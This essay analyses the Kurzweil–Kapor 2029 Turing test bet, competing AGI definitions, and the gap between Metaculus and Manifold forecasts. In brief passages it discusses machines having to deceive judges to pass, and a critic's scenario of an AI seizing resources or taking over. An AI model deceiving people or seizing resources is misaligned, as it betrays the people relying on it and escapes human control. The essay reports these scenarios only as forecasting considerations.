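Another, easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), asks about a system that meets four lower requirements, including a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one.

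Barnett, by contrast, defined AGI entirely by the Turing test. The LessWrong essay on AGI definitions had used the label *Barnettian AGI* for an older proposal of his. Barnett replied that that proposal was out of date and offered his long, informed, adversarial test as a "more thorough, and clearer definition of AGI".

The essay itself makes a good argument for a single test when it objects that nearly every definition of AGI except Turing's sets a standard most people couldn't meet. The Metaculus definition has this problem. Some people can do each of the four things it requires, but someone who could do all of them would be very unusual, and we don't usually deny that everyone else has general intelligence.

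Reeves calls Barnett's test "necessary but not sufficient". He would disregard a failure if the judges recognised the machine because it was too fast or too clever, and he wouldn't count a pass by a machine that lost coherence after a couple of hours. His own standard is a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that employers would generally prefer to a person for jobs done from home. That is close to what Ng wants to test.

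### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports their forecasts of when there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

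The forecasters last updated their answers on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the dates they predicted now look very late. Their other answers are still useful because they show whether the forecasters expected machines to pass the test and reach general capability at about the same time.

A survey afterwards defined AGI differently, as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world as much as that would. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, but they had given the advanced AI, with its Turing test, a 50% chance by 2060. Together, these answers imply at least a 37% chance that by 2070 a machine would have passed all four tests without AGI in this sense having arrived. The experts gave such AGI a 25% chance by 2070, so by the same reasoning their answers imply at least a 25% chance of that outcome.

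The comparison is rough because only about 33 superforecasters gave dates, while 78 answered the survey, which offered no reward for accuracy. On a third definition of AGI, the experts saw hardly any gap between passing the tests and reaching AGI. They gave a 45.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed, which fits well with a median of 2046 for the tests. So the experts expected that a machine that passed would fairly soon persuade Bostrom, but not take over most work.

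### Why the odds on the bet differ

The table gives the latest available forecasts for each question, with earlier ones where they show a change. Metaculus reports medians, and Manifold's forecast year is an average.

| Event | Earlier forecasts | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A machine passes the bet's test before 2030 (Metaculus) | – | 85% (October 2025) |
| Kurzweil's side wins the bet (Manifold) | 58% (April 2025), 60% (July 2025), 52% and 55% (November 2025) | 54% (June 2026) |
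| A machine passes Barnett's test (Metaculus) | – | May 2029 (October 2025) |
| A machine can pass a high-quality Turing test (Manifold) | 2031 (April 2025), 2036 (March 2026) | 2046 (May 2026) |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | October 2027 (October 2025) | September 2027 (mid-2026) |
| General AI (Metaculus) | September 2032 (March 2026) | November 2030 (mid-2026) |

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had 175 forecasters, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. In a smaller group of 41, the median forecast for the gap between a machine passing the weaker "silver" test and the development of AGI was 1.33 years. Metaculus' median dates for weakly general and general AI are more than three years apart. The two gaps needn't match, since the questions and forecasters differ, but 1.33 years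 looks optimistic beside the larger group's dates.

Forecasters expect general AI later than a pass on Barnett's test, but they could give these dates whether or not they thought that passing required general intelligence. The general AI forecast is for a system that has to pass the same Turing test and also build a model car, and such a system can't arrive before one that only has to pass the test.

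The disagreement about the bet is more interesting, because both sites are forecasting the same event. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was at 60% in July 2025. That November, Manifold listed two other markets on the bet, at 52% and 55%, beside its *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. A market with 985 traders was at 54% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

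Manifold's forecast may be lower because its traders worry more that no suitable test will take place. For Kurzweil to win, somebody has to hold a session, a developer has to enter a machine built to pass as human, and the machine has to pass. If both groups think such a machine would pass 85% of the time, Metaculus's 85% implies that the session and the entrant are certain, while Manifold's 54% implies about a 64% chance of getting both.

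Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market about a high-quality test, raise this worry. One says no tests seem to be planned. Another thinks Long Now will hold one in 2029 as promised, but that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet.

The same worry may explain why that market's expected year went from 2031 to 2046 in just over a year. According to Manifold, it was still 2036 in March 2026, and traders are unlikely to have become ten years more pessimistic about AI itself in the next two months. The market also puts every late or missing pass into a final category at about 2050, which sharply raises the average.

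The 2046 average doesn't fit with the odds on the bet. If a machine has a 54% chance of passing by the end of 2029, then even if every other possibility counts as 2050, the average can't be later than

0.54 × 2029 + 0.46 × 2050 ≈ 2039

If the average is 2046, the chance of a pass by 2029 is at most 19%. A machine that passes the bet's test has surely passed a high-quality Turing test, so at least one of the markets was badly wrong or was measuring something else.

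The scoring rules could also explain Manifold's 54%. A machine indistinguishable from a human has only about a 59% chance of passing a session in which it must succeed in two of three trials. A trader who was sure that such a machine would compete in one session should therefore be closer to Manifold's figure than to Metaculus's 85%. To justify 85%, a trader would have to expect a lenient committee, several sessions, or a machine that judges take for human more often than they do real people. The last is plausible, since GPT-4.5 achieved it in five-minute games.

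The odds might not converge even if traders knew that one site was wrong. Someone who believed Metaculus's 85% in June 2026 and bought at 54% could expect a return of about 57% by the end of 2029, or 14% a year. That return may not attract traders, even in play money, if other markets pay out next month.

### A test that nobody has held

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have held a test under either the bet's rules or Barnett's. Expense is a poor explanation, since a company that trains leading models could easily afford the bet's minimum of 72 hours of interviews.

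A lack of interest is more plausible. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge AI centre, describes the test as "largely abandoned as a formal AI benchmark years ago". The article it announces proposes that researchers stop asking whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a person. When interest in a test dies out, forecasts about it can become impossible to resolve. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* resolved as "ambiguous", presumably because the contest no longer existed.

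Developers may also not want to enter. One of Reeves's traders objects that if AGI has to pass a Turing test, a machine must be willing to deceive people to count as AGI. Reeves doubts that playing a role makes an AI dishonest in any sense that matters, but he suggests having the human foils pose as silicon versions of themselves, so that everyone "admits" to being artificial. Someone would edit the foils' spelling and delay the messages, and the foils would have to show they were human by what they can do instead of by saying so.

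That would test capability better than the bet's version does, because it would remove most of the ways a judge can win without finding a weakness. It would also be harder to organise, and the trader who raised the objection thinks there is no chance anyone will run it.

Without a test, a forecast that depends on one can go wrong in an odd way. In October 2022 the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. By mid-2026 the second date had moved almost ten years earlier, but the first had moved by only about a year at most. A date that is already close has less room to move, but forecasters may also be waiting for a silver-level Turing test that nobody is keen to hold. In December 2024, 791 of them had given a 60% chance on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*

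Reeves says he would probably not count a system as AGI if it could in principle meet the criteria but nobody had developed it into one that did. This makes a prediction market easier to settle, but it also means that a forecast of 2030 could be wrong even if the underlying technology exists by then.

### Useful while still detectable

The forecasting group Samotsvety defined AGI as a machine that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% of people who could also consult experts on various topics. This is a much stronger human opponent than usual, and gaps in the machine's knowledge could give it away because the human can get answers from experts. According to Hadshar, the group estimated in January 2023 that there was a 31% chance of such a machine by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050.

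A critic of an earlier set of the group's forecasts objected that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. The critic added that an AI might pass the test but change little, because regulation stopped people from using it or because it cost more than the workers it could replace. It might also pose no great danger, if it had no goals of its own or couldn't overpower anyone.

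The critic wanted forecasts of things closer to those concerns, such as economic growth, or the first year in which world energy use exceeds that of every earlier year by 30%. The energy measure would detect an AI that seized resources for itself even if GDP collapsed. Such measures are easy to check and don't depend on how a judge reacts to slang, but economic effects probably arrive well after the abilities that cause them, as the critic accepted in the case of growth.

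Events in 2026 support the first half of the objection. Scott Aaronson reported in November that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. The problem, which concerns the limits of efficient calculation, had been open since the late 1970s. In December, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. AI also does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

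None of this required a machine to pass as human. Whether a computer-checked proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a programmer who merges Claude's code knows that Claude wrote it. An organisation that waited for a long test before taking these systems seriously would not have started yet.

But mathematics and programming are only part of general capability. In June 2026, traders on one of Reeves's markets saw only a 26% chance that AI would become superhuman at solving mathematical problems before 2030 and before AGI. They apparently expected either that such an AI would be good at nearly everything else too, or that it would not arrive so soon. Results since then make it more likely that superhuman mathematics will come before AGI. The same autumn, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and all 15 businesses that models ran for Andon Labs lost money.

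As of 2026, AI is very useful but hasn't passed the test. The critic's case would be clearest if AI had also transformed the whole economy while judges could still identify it, and that hasn't happened yet. In the 2022 survey, AI counted as transformative if world output in some year exceeded the previous record by more than 15%, and growth is far below that.

Nobody knows whether judges could pick out today's strongest models in a two-hour test. GPT-5 did well in 15-minute games, and developers have released much stronger models since. If one of them passed a two-hour test now, the ability to pass might have arrived at about the same time as general capability, even though the test was run later.

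The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, will start in 2027 (jefftk 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). The Metaculus median for Barnett's test is 2029, two years later. If the 2027 estimate is right, a long test held in 2029 would be too late to warn of the explosion.

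### Five years of disputed claims

Kurzweil never expected a single result to persuade everyone. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), written after Goostman's supposed success, reports that he foresaw a long period of dubious claims. In his 2025 interview with TWiT, he said there would be about five years in which some people claimed that machines were passing and others didn't believe it. He thought the first claims had already been made, and that everyone would accept a pass by 2029.

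Five years from when he said this would be 2030, just after the bet's deadline, so he presumably dates the first credible claims a little earlier. The prediction has held up fairly well so far. Jones and Bergen reported a pass in a standard three-party test, and critics replied that five minutes was too short and the judges were not experts.

Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he described AGI by that date as "actually the same prediction". But he defines AGI as a system that can do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. No human foil can do that, so a machine could pass the bet's test while falling far short of his AGI. Kurzweil expects both in the same year because he thinks progress in computing drives both, and he may be right about the date even though the two achievements are different.

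His record makes the date somewhat more credible. He recalls that Stanford held a conference in about 2000 to examine his forecast that computers would pass the test in 30 years. He says the several hundred AI experts there agreed that computers would eventually pass, but most expected it to take 100 years.

But general agreement wouldn't win him the bet. In the interview he complained that the Turing test "is not very well defined". That is true of Turing's version but not of the bet's, which requires a formal session. Manifold's market on the bet also pays out only if Long Now announces a winner, so no other Turing test counts.

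One of the men could also concede. A trader on Manifold suggests that Kurzweil might do so if no developer will train a machine deceptive enough to pass, or that Kapor might if he decides that AI is intelligent enough to pass and only its honesty prevents it. A concession by Kapor would settle the bet without any judge questioning a machine for two hours, so it would add no evidence about what machines can do.

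Kapor seems to have made no recent public statement about the bet, and the $20,000 was still at stake in April 2026. Kurzweil could call an early session instead of waiting until 2029.
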